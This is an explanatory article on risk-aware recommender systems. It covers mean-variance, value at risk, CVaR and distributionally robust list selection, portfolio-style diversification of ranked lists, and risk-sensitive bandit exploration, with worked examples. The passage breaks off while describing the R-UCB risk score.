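# Risk-aware recommender systems: how risk enters recommendation decisions and what it costs

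## What does "risk" mean for a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a user by predicting what the user will value. Streaming services, shops, news sites and social media use these systems, and on large platforms most of what people watch, read or buy reaches them through a recommendation. A risk-aware recommender system also accounts for how wrong its predictions may be, how bad the outcome may be, and for whom. Research on these systems takes most of its measures of risk from finance and most of its learning methods from machine learning, and it now uses the word "risk" in several senses.

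### How a recommender chooses

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design. A model learns a score s(u, i, c) from logs of clicks, purchases and viewing time. The score is the predicted value of showing item i to user u in context c, such as the time of day or the type of device. Matrix factorization became the dominant method during the years of the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that opened in 2006. It gives every user and every item a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers, and scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. One entry might roughly track comedy against drama, though nobody sets this by hand. Newer systems produce the lists with neural networks but often compare them the same way.

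The system then shows the items with the highest scores. Yanagi, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection*, write this step as a small optimization problem. Let r̂ᵢ be the user's predicted rating of item i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the system recommends the item and 0 if it does not:

maximize Σ r̂ᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ = N

The solution is the top-N list. The problem represents each item as a single number, so a film with a predicted rating of 4 counts the same whether that prediction is based on thousands of ratings or three.

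Researchers tend to summarize evaluation results in the same way, by computing a quality score for each test user and reporting the mean. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz, 2023) gives an example of what the mean leaves out. It uses 1,500 test users to compare an older film recommender, which looks for items similar to those a user already liked, with a matrix factorization model that might replace it. The main score gives a liked film less credit the lower it appears in the list. The mean score rose from 0.057 to 0.061 with the new model, but about 30% of the users got worse recommendations.

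Suppose two recommenders serve the same ten users, and satisfaction is measured from 0 to 1. Recommender X gives eight users a satisfaction of 0.8 and the other two 0.1, while recommender Y gives everyone 0.6. X has the higher mean, 0.66 against 0.60, so a platform that chooses by the mean will deploy X, even though it leaves two users with a satisfaction of only 0.1. If Y gave everyone 0.66, the means would be equal, and a report of means alone would show no difference between the two recommenders.

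In *empirical risk minimization*, the standard training method, "risk" means only average loss. The method picks the model parameters θ that minimize (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on training case i. If loss is 1 minus satisfaction, X has an average loss of 0.34 and Y of 0.40, so empirical risk minimization selects X. In *Safe Collaborative Filtering*, Togashi, Oka and colleagues (2023) object to this method because averaging gives no special attention to harmful errors for the worst-served users. Elsewhere, "risk" is a rate that a designer wants to keep below a set limit, such as the rate of unwanted items in the recommended set in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025).

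### What is uncertain, who loses, and over what

Two papers can use the same formula for risk and still be about different problems. To interpret a risk figure, a reader needs to know what is uncertain, who bears the loss, and which cases the figure covers. The literature often conflates these three things.

A prediction can fail because the user's response varies, or because the system knows too little about the user or the item. Statisticians call the first *aleatoric* uncertainty and the second *epistemic* uncertainty. Bouneffouf (2014), in *R-UCB*, calls roughly the same pair "inherent" and "parametric". Responses vary because people click by accident, a form of noise that *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) mentions, and because they want different things on different evenings. *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation* (2026) treats this variety as a property of users' interests, separate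 from any weakness of the model. *Epistemic Uncertainty-aware Recommendation Systems via Bayesian Deep Ensemble Learning* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as coming from gaps in the data on users and items.

More data reduces only the epistemic part. If the figure of 0.1 for X's two unhappy users is based on a handful of clicks, it may make sense to collect more, but if it is based on years of behaviour, more data will change little and the platform has to recommend something else.

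The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is partly a matter of convention. Ekstrand and colleagues count as aleatoric anything that a reasonably complete system would not try to model, including differences between the users who happen to arrive, even if better knowledge could in principle explain them. A single figure can also mix sources of uncertainty in ways that aren't obvious. Yanagi and colleagues need to know how one user's ratings of different items vary together, but a single user rates far too few items to estimate this, so they use the ratings of all users. Their formula's term for uncertainty about one user therefore largely reflects disagreement among other users.

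A bad recommendation wastes the user's time or annoys them, and sometimes it costs them money or does worse harm. The platform loses something if the user leaves. The people who make or sell the items can lose too. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that recommenders favour creators who already attract engagement, which makes it harder for newcomers to find an audience. They add that even perfectly accurate scores would not fix this, because a ranking concentrates attention at the top, where small differences in score can produce large differences in visibility.

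The interests of the platform and its users overlap only in part. Togashi and colleagues argue for protecting dissatisfied users partly because losing them endangers the business. But suppose that X serves a million users, each with an independent one-in-five chance of ending up at 0.1. The standard deviation of one user's satisfaction is 0.28, while that of the average over a million users is 0.28 divided by 1,000, or 0.00028. A platform whose income follows average satisfaction therefore faces almost no risk from X, even though each user has a 20% chance of a poor result.

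*Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) examines risk within a single list. Someone who searches for "jaguar" may want the car or the animal, and a list of only cars fails everyone who wanted the animal. In the paper's toy example, 51% of users have one meaning in mind and 49% have the other, yet a two-item list that serves only the 51% still gets the best score on a common measure of diversity.

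Bouneffouf assesses risk at a particular moment, asking whether the user's current situation is a bad one for a useless suggestion, while Togashi and colleagues assess it over the whole population of users. Deploying a system can also be risky, because the system as a whole may perform worse than expected after launch or retraining. Ekstrand and colleagues repeated their film experiment 50 times with different data splits and random starting points. The new model's average advantage was not stable from run to run, but its gains for female users, whom the old system had served worse, were stable.

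A recommender can have low risk over one set of cases and high risk over another. Recommender Y has no variation between users. If a faulty retraining lowered all ten users to 0.3, the variation between them would still be zero.

### Variance and the mean-variance objective

Write R for the reward, here a user's satisfaction, and E[R] for its mean. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean:

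Var[R] = E[(R − E[R])²]

Under X, eight users are 0.14 above the mean and two are 0.56 below it, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.14² + 0.2 × 0.56² = 0.0784, compared with 0 under Y.

The *mean-variance objective*, which the economist Harry Markowitz proposed for investment portfolios in 1952, is the expected reward minus a chosen weight λ times the variance:

MV = E[R] − λ·Var[R]

X scores 0.66 − 0.0784λ, and Y scores 0.6 for any weight λ. The scores are equal at λ = 0.06/0.0784, or about 0.77. X is the better choice below that weight, and Y is better above it.

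The mathematics does not determine λ, and papers apply the weight to different terms. Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2022), in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, put the weight on the mean and write γE[R] − Var[R], so a larger γ means more tolerance of risk. On this scale, Y wins when γ is below about 1.31. *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety* (2014) combines the mean with the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. With a penalty on the standard deviation, a weight of 0.21 is enough to switch the choice to Y. A risk weight from one paper therefore cannot be used in another without checking the formula.

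A more serious objection is that variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose a change to Y raises two of the ten users from 0.6 to 1.0 and leaves the others at 0.6. The mean rises to 0.68, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.0256. At any variance weight above about 3.1, the mean-variance objective therefore ranks the improved version below the original, even though no user is worse off. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, identify the same defect in measures that add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean loss. Such measures violate monotonicity, the requirement that an option that never does worse than another must not count as riskier.

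### Value at risk and CVaR

Measures of the tail avoid this problem by looking only at the bad end of the distribution. Write L for the loss, here 1 minus satisfaction. X then has losses of 0.2 for eight users and 0.9 for two, and Y has a loss of 0.4 for everyone. *Value at risk* (VaR) at confidence level α is the smallest loss z that covers at least a share α of cases:

VaR_α(L) = min{z : P(L ≤ z) ≥ α}

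At 80% confidence, the value at risk of X is 0.2, because exactly eight users in ten lose no more than that. For Y it is 0.4, so X counts as the safer system even though it is the only one that serves any users very badly. At 81% confidence, the figure for X jumps to 0.9 and Y counts as safer. Value at risk also does not reflect how bad the cases beyond the threshold are. If X's two unhappy users fell from 0.1 to 0, its value at risk at 80% would still be 0.2. Tan and colleagues also note that spreading a portfolio over more holdings can increase its value at risk, a fault familiar from finance.

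*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst chosen share of cases. For a loss that varies continuously, it is the mean of all losses at or above the value at risk:

CVaR(L) = E[L | L ≥ VaR_α(L)], where the worst share is s = 1 − α

In the worst fifth of cases, the average loss is 0.9 for X and 0.4 for Y, so Y is better by CVaR at 20%. Measured as satisfaction, the averages are 0.1 for X and 0.6 for Y. Papers label the level in two ways, so "80%" in finance usually means the same tail as "20%" in a paper about badly served users.

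The formula above gives the wrong result when many cases share the same loss, as they do in X. Sarykalin and colleagues warn against averaging all losses at or above the value at risk. For X the value at risk is 0.2, and all ten users have at least that loss, so the result is the ordinary mean loss, 0.34. The correct calculation averages exactly the chosen share of cases, counting only part of a tied group if necessary. The worst quarter of X's users consists of the two unhappy ones and a happy one counted at half weight, with an average satisfaction of (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4)/2.5 = 0.24.

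Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way of computing CVaR that made it practical:

CVaR(L) = min over c of { c + (1/s)·E[max(0, L − c)] }

In words, the formula takes the average amount by which losses exceed a threshold c (counting zero where they do not), divides it by the tail share, and adds c. CVaR is the smallest total that any choice of c gives. For X with s = 0.2, every threshold from 0.2 to 0.9 gives the minimum, 0.9, and the lowest of these thresholds is the value at risk. A program can therefore minimize CVaR without first finding the value at risk. If the loss is a convex function of the decision and the permitted decisions form a convex set, the whole problem is convex, so every local optimum is also a global one. Both Togashi and colleagues and Takehi and colleagues start from this formula.

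A smaller tail share s makes the measure more cautious. At s = 100%, CVaR is the mean loss, and as s shrinks towards zero, it approaches the loss in the single worst case. For the two example systems, the preference switches from X to Y as s falls below 70%, the share at which the seven highest user losses under X average exactly 0.6. Takehi and colleagues prefer this adjustable measure to a pure worst-case rule, which would have to give priority to a meaning of "jaguar" that one user in a million intends.

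CVaR can be unreliable because it depends on so few users, only two out of ten in the figure for X at 20%. Sarykalin and colleagues caution that it can do worse than value at risk on new data if the tail is modeled poorly. This is a particular concern for recommenders, because the system may well have the least evidence about the users in the tail. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how users with inaccurate predictions receive less relevant items and then engage less.

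### Distributionally robust optimization

The calculations so far take the probabilities as known. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) drops that assumption. The designer specifies a set 𝒜 of plausible probability distributions and chooses the option x whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable distribution P in the set:

maximize over x the minimum, over P in 𝒜, of E_P[R(x)]

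Ten users are too few to establish that X fails exactly one user in five. If the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the lowest plausible mean for X is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, just under Y's 0.6, so Y is the robust choice. If the range is 15% to 25%, X's lowest mean is 0.625, so X is the robust choice. The choice depends on the width of the range, much as the mean-variance choice depends on λ.

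Yanagi and colleagues define their set of item-rating distributions by limiting how far the true mean ratings may lie from the predicted ones and how widely ratings may spread around the predictions. Raising either limit adds distributions to the set and makes the selection more cautious.

CVaR is a special case of DRO. The average satisfaction of the worst-served fifth of users equals the lowest mean that reweighting the users can produce if no user gets more than five times the normal weight. For X, the least favourable weighting puts all the weight on the two unhappy users and gives a mean of 0.1. The same number therefore measures both how satisfied the worst-served users are today and how low average satisfaction could fall if the mix of users changed within that limit.

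### Bandits, exploration and regret

A live recommender has to show items to find out how satisfied people will be with X or Y, and it sees responses only to the items it shows. The standard model of this problem is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In a *contextual bandit*, the system first sees a context, such as the user, time and place, then picks one action and observes the reward for that action only.

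The system can then use each choice for *exploitation*, which means showing what already looks best, or *exploration*, which means showing items of uncertain value to learn about them. Exploration reduces epistemic uncertainty, but the user who receives the experimental item risks a poor recommendation, while the benefit goes largely to later recommendations, many of them for other people. Bouneffouf notes that avoiding exploration is also dangerous, because a system that relies on inaccurate estimates can keep missing better items.

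*Regret* measures what the learning cost. It is the reward lost, over time, compared with always making the best choice:

Regret(T) = Σ [μ*(cₜ) − μ(cₜ, aₜ)], summed over the rounds t = 1 to T

Here μ(cₜ, aₜ) is the expected reward of the chosen action aₜ in context cₜ, and μ*(cₜ) is the expected reward of the best action available in that context. The two actions here are X and Y. If the system cannot tell users apart, X is the best action, and a learner that tries Y on 100 of 1,000 users has an expected regret of 100 × 0.06 = 6.

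Now suppose we can tell from the context which users X fails. The best policy serves X to eight users in ten and Y to the other two, with a mean of 0.76 and nobody below 0.6. Always serving X lowers the mean by 0.10, and always serving Y lowers it by 0.16. Part of the apparent conflict between raising the average and protecting the worst-served user came from treating all users alike.

Ordinary regret still depends only on average reward. When the context is uninformative, a learner that always serves X has no regret, even though a fifth of its users get 0.1. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) introduced a different benchmark, the action with the best trade-off between mean and variance. *Multiarmed Bandits Problem Under the Mean-Variance Setting* (2022) accordingly defines regret as the gap between the mean-variance of the rewards the learner collected and the best attainable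 mean-variance. With λ = 1, X scores 0.58 and Y scores 0.60, so Y is now the better choice and a learner that always serves X has regret.

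## Can a recommendation list be chosen like an investment portfolio?

A top-N recommender scores each item separately and shows the highest scorers. An investor who picked stocks this way might buy shares in ten oil companies, and a fall in the oil price would hurt all ten. Under Markowitz's portfolio theory, an investor judges the holdings together, by their expected total return and how much that total could vary. In 2009 the computer scientist Jun Wang adapted the theory to ranked lists in two papers, one written with Jianhan Zhu.

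Search engines had long followed the *probability ranking principle*, which ranks documents by their probability of relevance. Wang (2009), in *Mean-Variance Analysis*, proposed optimizing the top n results as a whole by choosing the list with the highest expected relevance at a given variance. Wang and Zhu, in *Portfolio Theory of Information Retrieval*, developed the idea for text search. They compared a search engine allocating list positions to documents with an investor allocating money to stocks. A document's relevance is uncertain because the query may be ambiguous, people want different things, and the scoring model may be wrong. These uncertainties are also linked across documents. If the person who typed "jaguar" wants the car, the pages about cars are all relevant.

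### The objective for a whole list

Let rᵢ be the uncertain relevance, or rating, of the item in position i, and let wᵢ be the weight of that position. The weights add up to 1 and get smaller further down, where fewer people look. The value of the list is R = Σ wᵢrᵢ, with mean and variance

E[R] = Σ wᵢE[rᵢ]

Var[R] = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼcᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is the *covariance* of items i and j, the average product of their deviations from their own means. It is positive if the two items tend to do better or worse than predicted together. Wang and Zhu choose the list that maximizes E[R] − b·Var[R], which is the mean-variance objective with b as the risk weight. Setting b = 0 gives the ordinary ranking.

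A covariance equals the correlation ρᵢⱼ times the two standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ, so the variance splits into two parts:

Var[R] = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, with the second sum over all pairs i < j

The variance of a ten-item list has ten terms for single items and 45 for pairs, so in longer lists most of the variance can come from correlations between items. Two equally uncertain items with a correlation of 1 make a list as risky as either item alone. If their correlation is −1 and their weights are equal, their errors cancel completely. The pair terms make the objective favour diversity, because an item that would succeed or fail together with the rest of the list raises the variance more than an unrelated item does. If b is large enough, the unrelated item scores higher even if its predicted rating is lower.

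Suppose a recommender must choose two of three films. Films A, B and C have predicted ratings of 4.3, 4.2 and 4.0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The ratings of A and B have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both films are space adventures, and C's rating is uncorrelated with either. For simplicity, the table adds the two ratings without position weights.

| Pair | Total predicted rating | Variance of the total | Standard deviation |
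|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8.5 | 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 | 1.90 |
| A and C | 8.3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |
| B and C | 8.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |

The pair A and B scores 8.5 − 3.6b, and the pair A and C scores 8.3 − 2b. A and B is the best pair when b is below 0.2/1.6 = 0.125, the two tie at that value, and A and C is the best above it. B and C is never the best pair, because A and C has a higher mean and the same variance. If each film has a position weight of one half, the mean halves but the variance falls to a quarter, so the threshold doubles to 0.25.

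Replacing B with C lowers the expected total from 8.5 stars to 8.3. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, which is only a rough approximation on a five-star scale, the probability that the two films together get less than 6 stars falls from about 9% to 5%, and the probability that they get more than 9.5 falls from about 30% to 20%. The penalty does not distinguish between these two changes. Wang and Zhu list a measure of "downside risk", which would count only bad surprises, as future work.

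With a real catalogue, nobody can compare all the lists. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten items from 1,000. Wang and Zhu therefore fill one position at a time, and at position k they choose the item with the largest value of

E[rₖ] − b·wₖσₖ² − 2b Σ wᵢσᵢσₖρᵢₖ, summed over the positions i already filled

In the film example, again with every weight equal to 1, this rule picks A first. For second place, B scores 4.2 − 2.6b and C scores 4.0 − b, so the rule picks C once b exceeds 0.125, the same threshold as before. In general, the rule can miss the best list because it never revises an earlier choice.

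"Diversity" has a narrow meaning here because covariances estimated from ratings ignore genre and subject. A western and a musical that the same people love count as similar. *Mean Variance Efficient Collaborative Filtering* (2023), which is about recommending stocks, describes portfolio diversification as quite different from diversity in recommender research, which usually means a list of dissimilar items.

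### When a cautious list is better

The benefit of low variance depends on how many good items the user needs. *Personalised Diversification Using Intent-Aware Portfolio* (Wasilewski and Hurley, 2017) gives an example in which the user wants one of two types of item. With probability 1/3 the user wants type 1, and both type 1 items are relevant. With probability 2/3 the user wants type 2, and each type 2 item has a 50% chance of being relevant. Any two-item list contains 2/3 of a relevant item on average, but the variance is 8/9 for a list with two type 1 items and 2/9 for a list with one item of each type.

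The mixed list also has a 2/3 chance of containing something relevant, against 1/3 for the list with only type 1. But it never contains two relevant items, while the type 1 list does a third of the time. A person who wants one film for the evening should prefer the mixed list, and the same reasoning is usually used to argue that diversity protects minority interests. Someone who wants several films of the same kind may reasonably prefer the riskier type 1 list.

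Wang and Zhu observed this difference in search experiments on five test collections of documents and queries, with human judgments of which documents were relevant. A positive b improved the score that depends on how early the first relevant result appears. A negative b, which rewards variance, improved average precision over a ranking of 1,000 results. They also counted how often at least k of the first ten results were relevant. When k was 1 or 2, the best b was positive on every collection, and for larger k it became negative.

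Their method beat the probability ranking principle in 175 of 180 comparisons across three scoring models, five collections and twelve quality measures, and 97 of the gains were statistically significant. But they tuned b on other queries from the same collection, and some of the largest gains were on measures that favour a negative b. On one collection of web pages, the share of queries with ten relevant results out of ten rose from 20% to 28%. The results therefore show that modelling how documents relate to each other helps, but not that caution is generally better.

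In a separate test, Wang and Zhu used 20 broad topics, each with between 7 and 56 subtopics. With one scoring model, the first five results covered 32.4% of subtopics, up from 29.8%. The best b was clearly positive for lists of up to 15 results and close to zero beyond 20, because a long list covers most subtopics anyway. Recommendation lists are often short enough for the choice of b to matter.

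Wang also applied the method to collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's ratings from those of other users, and found that it improved recommendations there too. Researchers can estimate the covariances between items from past ratings, but this gives the same estimates for everyone, so two space adventures carry the same joint risk for a lifelong fan as for someone who has never watched one.

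Shi and colleagues addressed this in 2012 with the *latent factor portfolio*. It builds on matrix factorization, but treats each number in a user's list (the user's taste for one *factor*) as uncertain and gives it a variance. If the factors vary independently, the covariance of items i and j for user u is

cᵢⱼ(u) = Σ qᵢₖqⱼₖσ²ᵤₖ, summed over the factors k

where qᵢₖ is item i's value on factor k and σ²ᵤₖ is the variance of user u's taste for that factor. Suppose two films have values of 0.9 and 0.8 on a factor that roughly tracks science fiction. For a user whose taste has a variance of 1 on that factor, it contributes 0.72 to the films' covariance. For one with a variance of 0.1 it contributes 0.072, and there is much less reason to separate the films. The method therefore diversifies more for users with wide or poorly known tastes. It is also cheaper to compute, because it needs variances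 for perhaps a hundred factors instead of covariances for every pair of items.

Wasilewski and Hurley personalized the covariances in another way, using the probability that a user is interested in each film genre. They tested this on one million film ratings by about 6,000 users, reordering each user's 100 best candidates into a list of 20. They also measured how much *precision*, the share of recommended items that are relevant, varied between users. Their method offered a range of compromises between mean precision and its variance. xQuAD, a leading diversification method, raised the variance but left mean precision about the same.

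Lower variance is weak evidence by itself, because variance also falls if every user gets equally bad lists. To check for this, Wasilewski and Hurley compared their lists with random reorderings, and their lists had higher mean precision at a similar variance. But when they took the genre probabilities from an older model that predicted relevance poorly, the method did little better than random reordering. Neither their method nor xQuAD increased the number of users who got at least one relevant film, although xQuAD's objective is derived from that goal.

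### Estimating covariances from sparse ratings

The main weakness of the portfolio approach is that most pairs of items have very few raters in common. MovieLens 100K, a standard dataset, contains 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, which is about 6.3% of all user-film pairs. The approach has to estimate 1.4 million covariances from these ratings. If users picked films at random, about four people would have rated both films in an average pair (943 × 0.063²). In samples of 1,000 users from BookCrossing, a dataset of book ratings, only 0.20% of user-book pairs have a rating. By the same calculation, only about one pair of books in 250 would have a reader in common. Real users concentrate on popular items, so only a few pairs have many raters in common and most have none.

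*Mean–variance portfolio optimization with shrinkage estimation for recommender systems* (Yasumoto and Takano, 2023) describes the usual estimate of the covariance between two items, which averages the products of the deviations for everyone who rated both. If nobody rated both, the estimate is zero. In the three-film example, this would make A and B look as safe as A and C, and A and B would be chosen at every risk weight. Optimization makes such errors worse, because a search for pairs with low covariances tends to select pairs whose covariances are underestimated.

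Yuichi Takano of the University of Tsukuba and several co-authors, Yanagi among them, have published three successive remedies. The earliest is *shrinkage*, which mixes the unreliable sample covariances S with a more stable target F:

Σ = (1 − δ)S + δF, with δ between 0 and 1

Yasumoto and Takano tried two targets. The *diagonal target* keeps each item's variance and sets every covariance between items to zero. With δ = 0.75, it would reduce the covariance of A and B from 0.8 to 0.2 and raise the threshold for switching to C from 0.125 to 0.5. The *matrix-completion target* fills in all the missing ratings with a collaborative filtering algorithm and computes covariances from the completed table. This gives every pair a covariance, but errors in the algorithm then affect the risk estimates too.

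They chose lists of five from each user's 50 highest-rated candidates, using three different rating predictors. They measured accuracy by the *F1 score*, which combines precision with recall, the share of the user's relevant items that made it into the list:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a list of five contains three of a user's six relevant films, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.55. They measured risk as the variance between users in the number of relevant items in the list.

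On MovieLens, F1 rose as δ increased. With the diagonal target and δ = 1, it was often higher than for the ordinary top-N list. At δ = 1, that target contains no covariances between films, so the objective ranks each film by its predicted rating minus a penalty for its variance. The improvement in accuracy therefore came from avoiding films that divide opinion rather than from combining films well. Lower values of δ, which keep more of the sample covariances, sharply increased the number of different films recommended across all users but lowered F1.

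Positive risk weights usually reduced the variance between users, though the diagonal target with a large δ sometimes did not. On BookCrossing, accuracy, variance and diversity often improved together. Yasumoto and Takano identified the good settings from the test results, so a platform that has to fix δ and the risk weight in advance may gain less. They also measured risk as variance between users, while the variance in their objective describes uncertainty about one user's ratings. The number of relevant items in a list varies between users partly because some users have many relevant items in the test data and others have only one or two.

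In 2024 Yanagi, Ikeda and Takano used *robust optimization*, which gives every estimate a margin of error and chooses the list that does best when errors within those margins are as harmful as possible. They describe the margin for an expected rating as the item's standard deviation divided by the square root of its number of raters. A film with a standard deviation of 1 gets a margin of 0.5 after 4 ratings and 0.1 after 100. Two further parameters limit how many of the means and covariances can be wrong at once, because assuming the worst about all of them would be too cautious.

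This approach treats errors in the means and in the covariances as unrelated. It can also produce a set of covariances that is impossible because it gives some weighted mixture of items a negative variance. The margin for each covariance is proportional to its estimated size, so a pair of items with an estimate near zero gets almost no margin, even if very few people rated both.

### Distributionally robust lists

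In March 2026 Yanagi and colleagues replaced the separate margins with a set of whole probability distributions. For one user, let r̂ be the vector of predicted ratings, r the vector of uncertain true ratings and Σ̂ the covariance matrix after shrinkage. The set 𝒜 contains every distribution P that satisfies both of these conditions:

(E_P[r] − r̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (E_P[r] − r̂) ≤ κ₁

E_P[(r − r̂)(r − r̂)ᵀ] ⪯ κ₂Σ̂

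The condition with κ₁ keeps the true mean ratings inside an ellipsoid around the predictions. The ellipsoid is longer in directions where ratings vary more, so the means of A and B can both be too high by a larger amount than those of A and C. The condition with κ₂ limits how widely ratings can spread around the predictions. The symbol ⪯ means that the limit applies to every weighted combination of items. The recommender then solves a max-min problem, with xᵢ and N as in the top-N problem:

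maximize over x the minimum, over P in 𝒜, of E_P[Σ rᵢxᵢ], subject to Σ xᵢ = N

The inner minimum has a simple form. Write σ(x) for the standard deviation of the list's total rating under Σ̂. The κ₁ condition allows the expected total to fall at most √κ₁ standard deviations below its prediction. The κ₂ condition limits the fall to √κ₂ standard deviations, because a distribution centred far from the predictions also has a large average squared distance from them. The worst-case value of a list is therefore

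Σ r̂ᵢxᵢ − √κ·σ(x), where κ is the smaller of κ₁ and κ₂

For the three films, the pair A and B is worth 8.5 − 1.90√κ and the pair A and C is worth 8.3 − 1.41√κ, so the choice switches to A and C when κ rises above about 0.17.

This formula is a mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Given the same estimates, any list that exactly maximizes it also maximizes the ordinary mean-variance objective with risk weight b = √κ/(2σ(x)). At κ = 1, the best pair is A and C, and the matching weight is 1/(2 × 1.41), or about 0.35, well above the threshold of 0.125. In practice, the robust method adjusts the weight to each user's candidates, while the usual method applies one weight to everyone.

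Yanagi and colleagues solve the problem numerically. They use duality, a standard optimization technique, to turn the max-min problem into a single maximization with auxiliary matrices. The new problem is still hard because it combines conditions on matrices with yes-or-no choices about items. Their algorithm handles these separately by keeping two copies of the list. Copy x can include fractions of items, while copy z must contain exactly N whole items. The algorithm brings the copies closer together by applying a penalty of γ times the total difference between x and z.

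1. Give each of the ten items with the highest predicted ratings an initial value of N/10 and all the others zero. Start with a tiny penalty, γ = 0.0001.
2. Hold z fixed and find the best x and auxiliary matrices. Without yes-or-no choices, standard software can solve this problem exactly.
3. Hold x fixed and update z by setting its N items with the largest values in x to 1 and the rest to 0. If N is 2 and x is (1, 0.3, 0.7), z becomes (1, 0, 1).
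4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.
5. If x and z now agree, stop. Otherwise multiply γ by 10 and return to step 2.

Yanagi and colleagues prove that if the process converges, it reaches a stationary point, meaning a solution that small changes do not improve to first order. They do not prove that it always converges or that it finds the best list. For the proof to work, they add a penalty on the size of the auxiliary matrices. Their experiments also use this penalty, so the resulting lists can differ from those of the exact formula.

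### What the experiments measured

The experiments used MovieLens 100K, BookCrossing and Yahoo! R3, a dataset of song ratings. Yanagi and colleagues kept users with at least 50 ratings on MovieLens and at least 20 on the other two. They trained on 60% of each user's ratings and tested on the rest. They then chose lists of 3 and 5 items for 100 random users, and repeated the process ten times. They compared the new method with ordinary mean-variance optimization and with the robust method of 2024, each at several levels of caution.

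They plotted accuracy, measured by F1, against diversity, measured as one minus the *Gini coefficient* of how often the system recommended each item. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all items are recommended equally often and close to 1 if a few items make up nearly all recommendations, so a higher diversity score means that recommendations are spread more evenly over the catalogue.

On MovieLens and BookCrossing, more diversity came with lower accuracy. On MovieLens, the DRO lists were more diverse than those of the other methods at the same accuracy, and the gap grew as accuracy fell. On BookCrossing, they stayed more accurate at high diversity. On Yahoo! R3, accuracy and diversity rose together, and DRO again gave more diversity at equal accuracy. Yanagi and colleagues suggest that a variety of songs matches listeners' tastes better in this dataset, though they did not test this separately.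 It is also unclear how much of DRO's advantage comes from robustness itself, rather than from risk weights that vary between users or the extra penalty in the algorithm.

The candidates for each user were only the items that the user had rated in the test set, whereas a live recommender has to choose from thousands of items, most of which the user would never pick up. A BookCrossing user with 20 ratings had about 8 candidates, so a list of five left out only about three. Part of the measured diversity also came from this restriction, because users had rated different items and no method could recommend the same five books to everyone.

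Neither measure shows whether risk fell. A worst-case objective is meant to protect users when the estimates are wrong, but the experiments did not report how bad the worst lists were or how much accuracy varied between users, as Yasumoto and Takano had done for shrinkage. One minus Gini is calculated over all users' recommendations together, so it can rise without any single list becoming safer. If ten users each get five films from a single genre, and the genre is different for each user, the recommendations are spread evenly over 50 films. But each user's whole list fails on an evening when that genre doesn't appeal.

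The extra caution also takes computing time. On an Apple M3 computer, DRO took 0.5 to 3.8 seconds per user on average, depending on the dataset and settings, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 seconds for ordinary mean-variance optimization. Yanagi and colleagues consider this practical for lists that a service prepares in advance. At 3.3 seconds each, a typical figure for MovieLens, lists for a million users would take one such computer 38 days, although the work is easy to divide among machines.

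## How can a recommender that learns by trial take risk into account?

The portfolio methods choose a list from estimates that already exist. A recommender that is still learning has to try uncertain items on some of its users, and researchers have proposed two main ways to take account of the risk to them. Djallel Bouneffouf's algorithms explore less when a bad recommendation would be especially unwelcome. A later approach keeps exploring as usual but learns how risky each item is, along with or instead of its average reward. (Limits based on the performance of an existing recommender are a separate approach.)

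### Exploring less in risky situations

*Context-Based Information Retrieval in Risky Environment* (Bouneffouf, 2014) defines risk as the possibility of disturbing or upsetting the user. Someone in a professional meeting needs the best available document, but the same person at home or on holiday may not mind an odd suggestion. *Considering the High Level Critical Situations in Context-Aware Recommender Systems* (Bouneffouf, Bouzeghoub and Gançarski, 2012) had already proposed a measure of which situations suit exploration. An early version of the algorithm exploited in "critical" situations and explored in all others. R-UCB replaced this division with a risk score from 0 to 1.

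R-UCB finds the past situation most like the present one and chooses among the documents it recommended then. It describes a situation by its place, its time and the people present, for example Paris, a workday and a finance client. Each of these is a concept in a tree that runs from general categories to specific ones. The similarity of two concepts is twice the depth of the deepest category they share, divided by the sum of their own depths. If Paris and Roubaix are both at depth 3 and France is at depth 2, the two cities' similarity is 2 × 2/(3 + 3) = 0.67. The similarity of two situations is the average of their similarities in place, time and people present.

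The risk score R is a weighted sum of three parts:

R = λ₁R_concept + λ₂R_similar + λ₃R_clicks

- **Concept labels.** Every concept has a risk level between 0 and 1, so meeting a client can count as riskier than being with friends. R_concept combines the levels for place, time and company.
- **Similarity to critical situations.** The system compares the present situation with a typical critical one. If the similarity is below a threshold B, R_similar is 1 − B + similarity, and otherwise it is 1. With Bouneffouf's threshold of 0.7, a similarity of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.8.
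- **Low click-through.** R_clicks is 1 if the click-through rate in a situation is at least two standard deviations below the average for all situations. Above that level, it falls in a straight line and reaches 0 only if users click on everything.

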